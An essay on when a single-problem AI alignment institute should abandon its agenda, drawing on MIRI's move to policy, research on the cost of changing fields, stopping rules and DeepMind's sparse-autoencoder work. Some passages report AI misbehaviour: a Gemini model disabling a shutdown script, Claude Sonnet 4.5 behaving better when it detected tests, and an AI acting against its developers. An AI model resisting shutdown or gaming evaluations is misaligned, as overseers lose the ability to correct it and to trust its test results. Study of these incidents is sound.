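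That product was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. It reached seventh on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the two writers drew millions of views. MIRI reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

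The technical governance team published a research agenda and a draft of an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. It also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a team researcher, was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verifying AI agreements. Members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, reports that one of them, Brad Sherman, held up the book in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username).

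MIRI estimates that it spent about $12.7 million in 2024 and 2025. With this money it gained a larger audience and more access to officials than its research on agent foundations had ever brought. A member of MIRI's staff described the book as a little evidence that the organisation can succeed at work it has never done before. That is fair, but the goal was an international halt, and governments had not agreed to one by late 2026. MIRI said at the end of 2025 that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

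Some outsiders doubted that the book would have much effect. *Book Review*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that the book was not the masterpiece that would jolt people awake and lead to concrete policy. The notes to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode about Soares, describe a public that had moved on from the subject and now used AI to plan children's birthday parties.

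By the autumn of 2026 attention had returned, but largely because of events that MIRI did not cause. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, traces Soares's wider audience to September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had suggested organising colleagues instead. Soares later said he was glad Coxon ignored the advice. The July attack on Hugging Face had also shown the public an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, which Soares said gave him hope.

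American politics was changing for other reasons too. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that an industry campaign group, which had started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Groups in favour of AI safety, meanwhile, had become a major source of campaign money. Eight state attorneys general were suing OpenAI over harm to minors, a concern quite different from MIRI's.

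The change in public opinion in 2023 can't count as a result of the move either, because it was one of the reasons for the move. Yudkowsky's article contributed to that change, but so did ChatGPT and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio.

MIRI may still deserve credit for preparation, because a book and a draft agreement already existed when the attack on Hugging Face made people look for an explanation. The value of that preparation depends on what politicians would have read or proposed otherwise, which nobody has measured. The results so far show that MIRI could do the new work, but not that it was better than what Thiergart proposed, because MIRI never tried that on the same scale.

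### What researchers lose by changing fields

The institute's leaders guessed that their theorists would keep 70% of their output. They could check this guess against *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the study used more than 25 million papers from 1970 to 2015 in 154 fields, and 1.7 million US patents in 127 technology classes.

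Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that its authors had cited before:

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the new and old citations

Cosine similarity is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if it cites none of them. Suppose a physicist used to take half her citations from journal A and half from journal B, and now takes half from B and half from C. The similarity is (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, so her pivot size is also 0.5. For papers with several authors, the study averaged their pivot sizes.

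A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Patents showed a penalty as well, and it grew over the decades.

Researchers may change fields because their old work is going badly, so the move itself might not be the cause of their weaker results. COVID-19 helps separate the two because it gave scientists in many fields a reason to move that had nothing to do with how well their work was going. Their COVID papers were too new to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues looked at how often papers in the same journals usually became hits. COVID papers did better than other papers on average, but among them, those by authors who had moved further from their earlier work did worse. The working-paper version by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Adaptability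 and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, also compares large teams with small ones, funded work with unfunded, and new teams with established ones. The penalty appeared in all these groups.

The COVID result shows that an organisation that changes course to an urgent topic can gain enough extra impact to make up for some or all of the penalty, but people who already know the topic will gain more. In the institute's comparison, the topic's urgency belongs in the value of success, and its distance from existing work belongs in the last factor.

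A hit rate of 2.2% is only 30% of 7.4%. If the theorists kept 30% of their output rather than 70%, the tests would be worth 2.4 points and staying would be better even with two years left. But the 30% figure probably overstates the loss, because hits are the top 5% of papers, and a researcher in a new field may do useful work long before producing anything outstanding.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned one evaluation of the working paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad scope but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. As other explanations, the evaluator suggested that rewards for work in a new field may arrive later and that what journals prefer to publish may have changed over time. The evaluator would also have liked distance to be based on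 fields rather than journals. When it is based on journals, a biologist who reads a different set of biology journals may look as if she has moved a long way.

Timing matters most to an organisation with a deadline. The study may underestimate the benefits of moving if they come after ten years, but an institute with four years left would not receive those benefits anyway.

*The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion article in Undark, blames the penalty on science's bias against researchers who leave their established field. If that is the main cause, the new work may be as good as the old but get less attention. That would be more reassuring for the institute than for MIRI, because a test that detects a dangerous model is useful even if nobody cites it, while MIRI's policy work succeeds only if people listen.

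*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It found that PhD applicants who changed fields were less likely to be admitted, even though they had little reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty. But applicants who changed fields and were admitted were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so prejudice can hardly be the whole explanation. If a respected partner in AI testing cut the institute's 30% loss by three quarters, the tests would be worth 7.4 points. This assumption is generous, because the three-quarters figure is for PhD admissions rather than output. Even so, staying would still be better with five years left.

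Keeping the same agenda can also do harm when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning researchers and found that those who stuck to their earlier topics published more. But their work had less impact in the years after 2013, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took over the field. The gap in impact grew gradually over the decade. Both findings can be true, because a researcher's first papers in a new area may be weak while the old area slowly loses importance. The institute might do well to accept the early loss from switching if it has a decade, but in four years it would bear most of that loss and see little of the gain.

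### Why organisations differ from individual scientists

Organisations can avoid some of the penalty by hiring. MIRI recruited communications staff and governance researchers rather than retraining all its mathematicians, so switching mainly took the time and money needed to build new teams. Hiring didn't solve everything, since Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers still handled most of the meetings with policymakers in 2025, and MIRI was looking for people with policy experience to help them. An institute that replaces its staff also has to consider what the old staff will do elsewhere. If they leave alignment altogether, the loss of their work counts against the switch.

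Equipment and shared skills can also make it easier for an organisation to change fields than for its individual members. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) mentions two particle physics laboratories, DESY in Germany and SLAC in California, that moved into photon science, which uses intense light to study materials. Accelerators can produce that light, so the laboratories could still use much of what they knew about building and running them. A theory institute may have other assets that are useful in a new field, such as contacts in AI companies or a reputation for careful proofs.

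The same study followed 2,094 particle physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and collaborators changed their research more. The invented institute hired its twelve people because they suited one approach, so it probably has little of this variety. Its leaders could ask each researcher what else they have worked on before applying the same 0.7 to everyone.

On the other hand, a one-problem organisation that changes course may lose its donors, and citations don't measure that loss. The pivot penalty is therefore good evidence that the institute should allow for some loss from switching, but the institute has to estimate the size itself. For instance, it could let two theorists build tests for three months and compare their output with that of experienced testers.

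### Working as if the problem were easier

Some people who think alignment is probably too hard choose to work as if it were easier. They reason that if alignment is hard, everyone is doomed, so researchers may as well prepare only for the case in which it is easy. Similarly, a card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as though it will be.

This is correct if nothing at all can be done in the hard case. But most people who use the argument believe only that the hard case is unpromising, and then they should give each case weight according to how likely it is and how much their work would help:

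value of a plan = chance that alignment is hard × gain if hard + chance that it is easy × gain if easy

Suppose the institute's leaders think there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard, and compare three plans by how many percentage points each would take off the risk of catastrophe:

| Plan | Gain if alignment is hard | Gain if it is easy | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve today's training methods | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
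| Do long-term theory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Support policies that buy time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaders who assume that alignment is easy will choose to improve training methods. If they weigh both the easy and hard cases, they will choose theory. If they then decide that theory would gain only 0.2 points in the hard case, its weighted gain falls to 0.26. Improving training methods then beats theory, as the card player would argue, but policy is the best plan.

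People who prefer to work on the easy case can accept this formula and dispute the numbers. If both cases are equally likely, improving today's methods is worth 1 point, theory 0.75 and policy 0.6. Their choice is then reasonable, even if they accept that alignment may be hard. But they should consider how many others have made the same choice, because the most useful work on the easy case may already have enough people. If every researcher assumes that alignment is easy, nobody will be working on the hard case, which may turn out to be the real one.

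MIRI warned in 2024 against "piling on optimistic assumptions", although it also thought giving up would be a mistake. The danger grows quickly with the number of assumptions, since a plan that depends on three independent ones, each with a 50% chance of being true, applies in only one case out of eight. MIRI also expected any breakthrough to come from an unexpected direction, and thought people with an accurate picture of the situation would be better placed to use it.

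The institute's staff could make the same mistake about their own approach. They might say that if the approach is a dead end they have already failed, so they should plan as if it were sound. If it is sound, it has an 18% chance of producing a solution within two years, which would make staying worth 16.3 points, nearly three times as much as the tests. But the approach has only a 33% chance of being sound, which lowers the value of staying to 5.4 points, and the tests can succeed even if the approach isn't sound.

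## Setting tests and stopping dates

With five years left, staying with the agenda is worth about twice as much to the invented institute as switching to tests that catch dangerous AI models. But this assumes a 33% chance that the approach is sound, and the leaders would like a better estimate of that chance before they commit to another stretch of work. They can get one by testing the approach. Before they see the result, they should decide which result would make them stop, because a bad one is easy to explain away afterwards.

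MIRI published forecasts of its progress for several years, but the forecasts did not include a score at which it would cut back the work, so its low scores for 2018 did not determine whether it should continue.

A usable stopping rule sets a measurable target, a deadline and a consequence. One example is "If we have not settled four of our ten open questions by 30 June, half the team will move to other work." An outsider can check the count, and everyone knows what will happen if the target is missed. If the rule were "We will review our direction if progress is disappointing", staff would have to argue in July about what counts as disappointing.

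The rule is also likely to be fairer if the staff write it early. In January neither the believers nor the sceptics know how many questions the staff will settle, so they can discuss how many a sound approach should settle, whereas in July each side would propose the number that suits it.

### Do people really stay too long?

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on it in 1976. Business students played an executive at a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done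 well gave it 46.0%. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first decision.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, but found no escalation. Armstrong and colleagues moved the decision from research to advertising and product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 participants. On average, participants gave 54.1% of the new money to a division that had done badly and 55.2% to one that had done well.

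In a 2021 study in Economics and Business Review, Michał Białek and two colleagues used Staw's original wording, translated into Polish, with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. People gave more money to successful projects than to failing ones, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication and a 2022 attempt as mixed. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

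Staw's figures do not show that the students chose badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students knew too little to predict which division would earn more. A research division with poor results might need more money, or it might be hopeless.

Research on sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover, avoids some of this difficulty. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine an aircraft company developing a plane that radar could not easily detect, after a rival had brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% of people would have paid to finish it. When it had not yet started, only 17% would have spent the same sum on such a plane. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared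 with 3.3 for those who had paid less for the same tickets.

The aircraft example applies imperfectly to research because the company that had spent more was also closer to finishing, which is a good reason to continue. An institute that has spent seven years without getting visibly closer to its goal has the sunk cost but lacks that reason.

In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was clearly better, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own, so most of it came from the work they had put in.

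The evidence therefore suggests that some people stay too long under some conditions, but not that every decision to continue is a mistake. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) helps to identify those conditions. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and when the news meant a financial loss. Both conditions usually apply to the founder of a stalled institute.

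Leaders may also have a selfish reason to persist. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner report experiments with 3,888 people in which observers considered those who stuck with a failing choice more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A director who fears that donors will react the same way might carry on despite knowing that the odds are poor. A stopping rule that the donors have seen in advance could help, because the director would then be keeping a promise by stopping.

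Some direct evidence supports planning ahead. Doerflinger et al. (2017) had participants make if-then plans to think carefully at a critical moment. In three experiments, one on business investment and two based on poker, this made people less likely to stick with a failing choice. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied a working organisation rather than students and found conditional support for giving the later decision to somebody who had not made the first one. Both measures require few resources, so an institute can justify adopting them even if the bias towards persisting turns out to be small.

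### Drug companies with a single candidate

Many small drug companies resemble one-problem research organisations because they have only one promising drug. A drug usually goes through a small Phase I trial, mainly to check its safety, then a Phase II trial to look for signs that it works, and finally a large Phase III trial. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared companies that had not yet brought a drug to market with large, established ones, using a sample of 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002.

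The small companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of small companies were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, at their shareholders' expense, whereas managers with several drugs in development found it easier to drop a weak one.

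Part of this behaviour might be reasonable. A company with nothing else to develop has a low opportunity cost, so it should test drugs that a company with ten better candidates would drop. But its shareholders can invest their money elsewhere, so their opportunity cost is as high as any other investor's.

The pattern was stronger in small companies with large cash reserves, which supports the less flattering explanation. A company short of money has to persuade investors to pay for the next trial, while one with large reserves needs only its managers' approval. Reserves allowed MIRI to change course without a crisis, but they would equally allow another organisation to avoid changing for years. An institute therefore has more need of its own stopping rule when its reserves are larger.

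The comparison between small and large companies needs some caution. Arora and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, studied more than 3,000 drug projects and warn that companies choose which compounds to put into trials partly for commercial reasons, such as expected market size. Drugs from small and large companies may therefore differ before trials begin. This difference could explain some of the weaker Phase II results, but it would not by itself explain why reserves made a difference.

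### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. An SAE rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide a readable version of any activation, which would make many other interpretability tasks far easier. Ideally, each feature in an SAE's dictionary would stand for something a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a mention of violence. Some of the team's dictionaries had about 131,000 features, but almost all the features have a weight of zero for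 any given text.

The team judged its SAEs mainly by two measures. Reconstruction error is how far the SAE's version of the activations differs from the original. Sparsity depends on how many features the SAE uses at once, and fewer is better. The two trade off, because an SAE allowed to use 200 features at once can copy the activations more accurately than one allowed only 20. The team looked for designs with a smaller error at the same sparsity, and found some.

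The interpretability team had no way to calculate how small the error had to be before an SAE would reveal, for example, that a model was lying. LIGO's physicists, by contrast, could calculate how many more collisions they would detect for each improvement in sensitivity. The interpretability team later concluded that it had learned little about its main hope in the first six months, and that it could have progressed much faster with better measures.

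The team then tried SAEs on a task that other people cared about, detecting whether a user was asking a model for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A computer learns the weights from labelled examples. The researchers compared this kind of probe with probes that used only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

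To make the prompts difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 new examples of the same kind and on 3,850 from other collections, which included jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training examples.

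They scored the linear probe by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. They also measured how much a linear probe lost when it read the SAE's version of the activations in place of the originals:

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
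| Loss with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE given extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked about one pair in a thousand wrongly. A linear probe using the original SAE's version of the activations would rank about one in twenty wrongly. This loss of accuracy was 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts of the same kind, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered most where the researchers had hoped the SAE would help.

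Probes that used the SAE's features directly did no better. Those limited to one feature were generally much worse than the linear probe, even on the training prompts. Those with about twenty features could match it on familiar kinds of prompt but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chats closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way. An early version of the experiment relied on an SAE feature for question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which also improved the linear probe, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. They thought they could probably have found the fault by simpler means with more time.

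In the same report, the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs. It called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but other groups had also reported failures when using SAEs for different kinds of probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and said it might return to the research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. Naming such conditions makes stopping easier, because people who disagree know what evidence could reopen the question.

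### Did the test measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what SAEs are for. In his view, even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce better probes. The experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. It might not, however good the SAE is, in which case the result would count against this use of interpretability in general.

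Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. He gave the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on gender. Someone who can identify the gender features can remove them without collecting new examples that separate gender from profession. The example also shows how hard it is to find a convincing test, because researchers later discovered that deleting gendered words from the text worked well too. Marks accepted this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

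Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision rested on several failures and on flaws in the SAEs themselves. He also thought a useful tool should work for detecting harmful intent, because people care about that task. Smith and colleagues partly agreed with Marks. The experiment left them more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

Duhem's argument applies here as well. The prediction assumed that the SAE was good and that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, and its failure does not show which assumption was wrong. Yet several weak tests can together provide stronger evidence than one. If a good SAE would fail each test with a probability of 50%, and a poor one with a probability of 80%, then someone who starts with a 50% belief that SAEs are good should lower it to 38% after one failure and to 20% after three independent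 failures. Marks's objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on the harmful-intent test alone, but a weaker one against the whole decision, unless the other tests shared the same mistaken assumption.

### DeepMind's rules of December 2025

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had turned these lessons into general advice. It recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help advanced AI go well, and choosing a proxy task to measure progress towards it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error was a poor proxy task by that standard.

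Some projects start with a proxy task. Others start from curiosity, and for these the team sets limits:

1. Fix the length of the exploration before it begins. The team aims for a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working.
2. Stop every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work has found anything.
3. When the time is up, look for a proxy task on which the findings make a difference, ideally with the help of someone outside the project.
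4. If no such task turns up, drop the idea or extend the time once, again with a fixed limit.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of researchers reading records of how Google's Gemini 3 behaved in training. They may follow anything strange they find, but after about two weeks they should be able to show that it is true and useful.

The team also advises trying simple methods first. It once investigated why a Gemini model, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled the script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, and the model then always complied. This was a small proxy task, because the researchers made a prediction that could have failed and tested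 it without complicated tools.

A two-week limit works well for a team that has many ideas and can switch between them easily. If an idea fails, the researchers keep their jobs, their tools and most of their knowledge, and can soon start on the next one. An institute that drops its whole agenda loses much more. It could apply DeepMind's rules to single ideas within the agenda, but it needs a stronger test before it gives up the agenda itself.

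### What a test is worth

Suppose the institute can try its approach on a simplified version of the problem. The leaders expect 80% of sound approaches to pass and 20% of unsound ones. With the unrounded starting probability of 33.2%, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of being sound after a pass = (0.8 × 0.332) / (0.8 × 0.332 + 0.2 × 0.668) = 67%

chance of being sound after a failure = (0.2 × 0.332) / (0.2 × 0.332 + 0.8 × 0.668) = 11%

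The institute has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, staying is worth 23.6 points, so it should stay. If it fails, staying is worth only 3.9 points, less than the 5.6 points for switching, so it should switch. Before the result is known, the plan is worth:

0.399 × 23.6 + 0.601 × 5.6 = 12.8 points

Staying without a test is worth 11.8, so the test adds about 1 point before its cost. The benefit comes entirely from cases in which the institute fails the test and changes course. If the leaders would carry on whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing to them.

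The same is true of a test that is too weak to change a sensible decision. Switching is better only when the chance that the approach is sound falls below 16%. If 60% of sound approaches and 40% of unsound ones passed the test, a failure would lower that chance only to 25%. The institute should then stay with the approach after either result, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

The leaders could also wait and treat each year without a solution as evidence, but this is slow. In the model used earlier, the chance would fall to 16% only after almost ten more years without success. A single failure on the simplified problem would immediately take it below that level.

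The main drawback of the test is the time it takes. If all twelve researchers had to stop their other work, and the value of switching fell in proportion to the delay, the test would be worth running only if it took less than about five and a half months. The team would lose less time if a few people ran the test while the others carried on, or if the simplified problem was a step they needed to take anyway.

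Testing can also lead to mistakes. One sound approach in five fails the test, so there is a 7% chance that the institute will give up an approach that would have worked. There is a 13% chance that it will carry on with a dead end. The leaders should tell staff both figures before the test, so that nobody takes a failure as proof that the idea was worthless.

### Stopping rules at X and ARPA-E

X, a laboratory for risky inventions owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran a project called Foghorn that tried to extract carbon dioxide from seawater and combine it with hydrogen to make fuel. The team set a price that the fuel would have to reach within a few years to compete with petrol. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how to reach that price in time, and X ended the project in 2016.

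Foghorn could measure its progress by price per gallon, which was close to its real goal. Alignment research lacks that advantage. X also praises and rewards teams that close their own projects, and it can give them other work. This addresses the problem that Guedj and Scharfstein found in small drug companies, whose managers had nothing to move to. A one-problem institute can partly copy X's approach by promising in advance to pay its researchers for several months after a stop, while they look for a new project or job.

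At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, programme directors, rather than the scientists they fund, decide whether to end a project early. The scientists agree on milestones, and the directors review their progress. In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to describe how the directors manage risk. The directors also revise budgets, timelines and milestones.

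This arrangement separates the people who proposed a project from those who decide whether it continues, as Dunegan and colleagues suggest. It also lets the directors respond to what they learn instead of choosing only between full funding and none. However, a director may misjudge unfamiliar research, and milestones that can change are easier to weaken. The hypothetical institute could ask two or three outside researchers to score its test and approve any change to the rule, with the reasons in writing.

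### How stopping rules go wrong

Results on a proxy task can improve without matching progress towards the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind describes an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and behaved most ethically then. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations connected with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. An organisation that had planned to stop when the rate reached zero would have declared success too early.

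Measures of understanding can fail in the same way. One way to judge an SAE is to average scores for how well people or AI models can explain each feature. Imagine an SAE with 100,000 features, of which 97,000 each respond only to one particular pair of words. These are easy to explain but rarely active. The other 3,000 account for nearly all the activity, and no one can explain them. The average would suggest that 97% of the SAE is readable. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case like this and recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

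Proxy tasks may also favour the wrong kind of research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple alternatives on a practical task, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand a model. Google DeepMind had already argued that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that others have hidden in a model. That answers the objection only where somebody can build such a task, and nobody may yet know how to build one for a new theory of agents.

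It also matters when researchers choose the task. Google DeepMind allows researchers on exploratory projects to look for a proxy task after they have made their findings. This is reasonable for generating ideas, but risky as a basis for a stopping rule. Suppose the institute's researchers may try five independent tasks, each like the one above, and report whichever they pass. An unsound approach would then have a 67% chance of passing at least one. A reported pass would raise the chance that the approach is sound from 33% to only 42%, compared with 67% if they had named a single task beforehand.

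Time limits cause the opposite problem when they are too short. Suppose a sound approach takes six months on average to produce its first encouraging result, with the same chance each week, and an unsound one never produces any. A sound approach then has only a 7% chance of producing one in the first two weeks. A team that stops after two weeks without a result has learned almost nothing, because the chance that its approach is sound has fallen only from 33% to 32%. After six months without a result, that chance falls to about 15%, just below the level at which the institute should switch, and after a year it falls to 6%.

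A sensible limit therefore depends on how soon a sound approach should show results, and theorists usually need longer than people who run experiments on existing models. Google DeepMind accepts that slower kinds of research, such as designing new architectures for AI systems, need more time. It also treats the two weeks as a checkpoint, after which researchers who see signs of progress may continue. But theorists who ask for longer should say what they expect to have by the end. Otherwise, they could use the slowness of theory to justify continuing with an approach that has reached a dead end.

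The right time limit can also change. If new AI tools let theorists check in a day what used to take six months, a limit set two years ago may be far too generous. A serious illness or a broken computer cluster might justify more time. Such events change how fast leaders should expect a sound approach to progress. A disappointing test result does not, so it should never be the reason for extending the limit.

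## Deciding how many should stay on the problem

Under one stopping rule suggested earlier, half the invented institute's team would move to other work if the staff settled too few of their open questions. The right share to move depends partly on how many people elsewhere already work on the same approach and partly on how much a small team can achieve.

### Ten teams and two approaches

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses simple mathematics to work out how a scientific community should divide its members between methods. In its example, a group of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. If X-rays don't work on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

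In the simplest version of the model, an approach gains a lot from its first few teams and less from each later one:

chance of success with n teams = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the approach's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly adding teams brings the chance of success close to p. Suppose there are ten teams and two approaches, with k = 1/2 for both. The better approach has p = 0.6, the other has p = 0.2, and they succeed or fail independently.

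| Teams on the better approach | Teams on the other | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 64.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 64.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 64.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 63.3% |

The best division is seven teams on the better approach and three on the other, even though every team would agree that the second approach is only a third as promising. This is because each extra team on the same approach adds less to the chance of a solution. When nine teams already work on the better approach, a tenth adds 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points if it tries the other approach.

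Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two approaches can't both succeed, so that their chances simply add up. The best number of teams for the better approach is then:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the total number of teams. With the figures above, n is 6.1, so six teams should take the better approach and four the other. The formula also shows when a community should divide at all, which is when kN is larger than ln p₁ − ln p₂. In other words, it should divide if it has many teams, if a few teams are enough to make good use of an approach, or if the two approaches are about equally promising.

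Small communities should usually concentrate on one approach. If the two approaches are independent, the first four teams should all work on the better one, and a fifth should try the other. Dividing the teams also fails if both approaches rest on the same assumption. In the extreme case, where the second approach succeeds only when the first does too, splitting ten teams seven and three gives a 58.2% chance of success, which is lower than if all ten had stayed together.

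Kitcher's historical examples include one minority that was right and one that was wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected continental drift because physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, after nearly all other chemists had given it up. Kitcher thinks both minorities were good for their fields, even if Priestley was being unreasonable. On this view, a person can be useful working on an approach that will probably fail, provided few others are working on it.

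### Credit for being first

The model doesn't explain why any team would choose the worse approach. Kitcher's answer is that ambition would lead some teams to do so. Suppose each approach that succeeds earns a prize, and every team on it has an equal chance of winning that prize. If all ten teams are on the better approach, each has a 6.0% chance of a prize. A team that moves alone to the other approach has a 7.9% chance, so one will move. A second team would have a 6.3% chance there and a 6.6% chance if it stayed, so no others follow. The teams settle at nine and one, which gives a 62.5% chance of a solution. That is better than if every team had picked the more promising approach, but not as good as a split of seven and three.

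Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, by which scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that the rule suits research because discovering the same thing again is worth little to society. The rule gives researchers a reason to look for approaches with less competition, though it can seem harsh on someone who finishes a week late.

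Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme that pays scientists according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example, that scheme would split the teams six and four, leaving slightly too few on the better approach. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) reports Strevens's conclusion that the priority rule draws more people to the better project and so comes closer to the best division.

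The rule can also draw too many teams to the better approach. If the two approaches compete for a single prize, and each is equally likely to finish first when both would succeed, a lone team on the second approach has only a 5.5% chance of winning, so all ten teams stay on the better one. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the rule can fall short of its potential.

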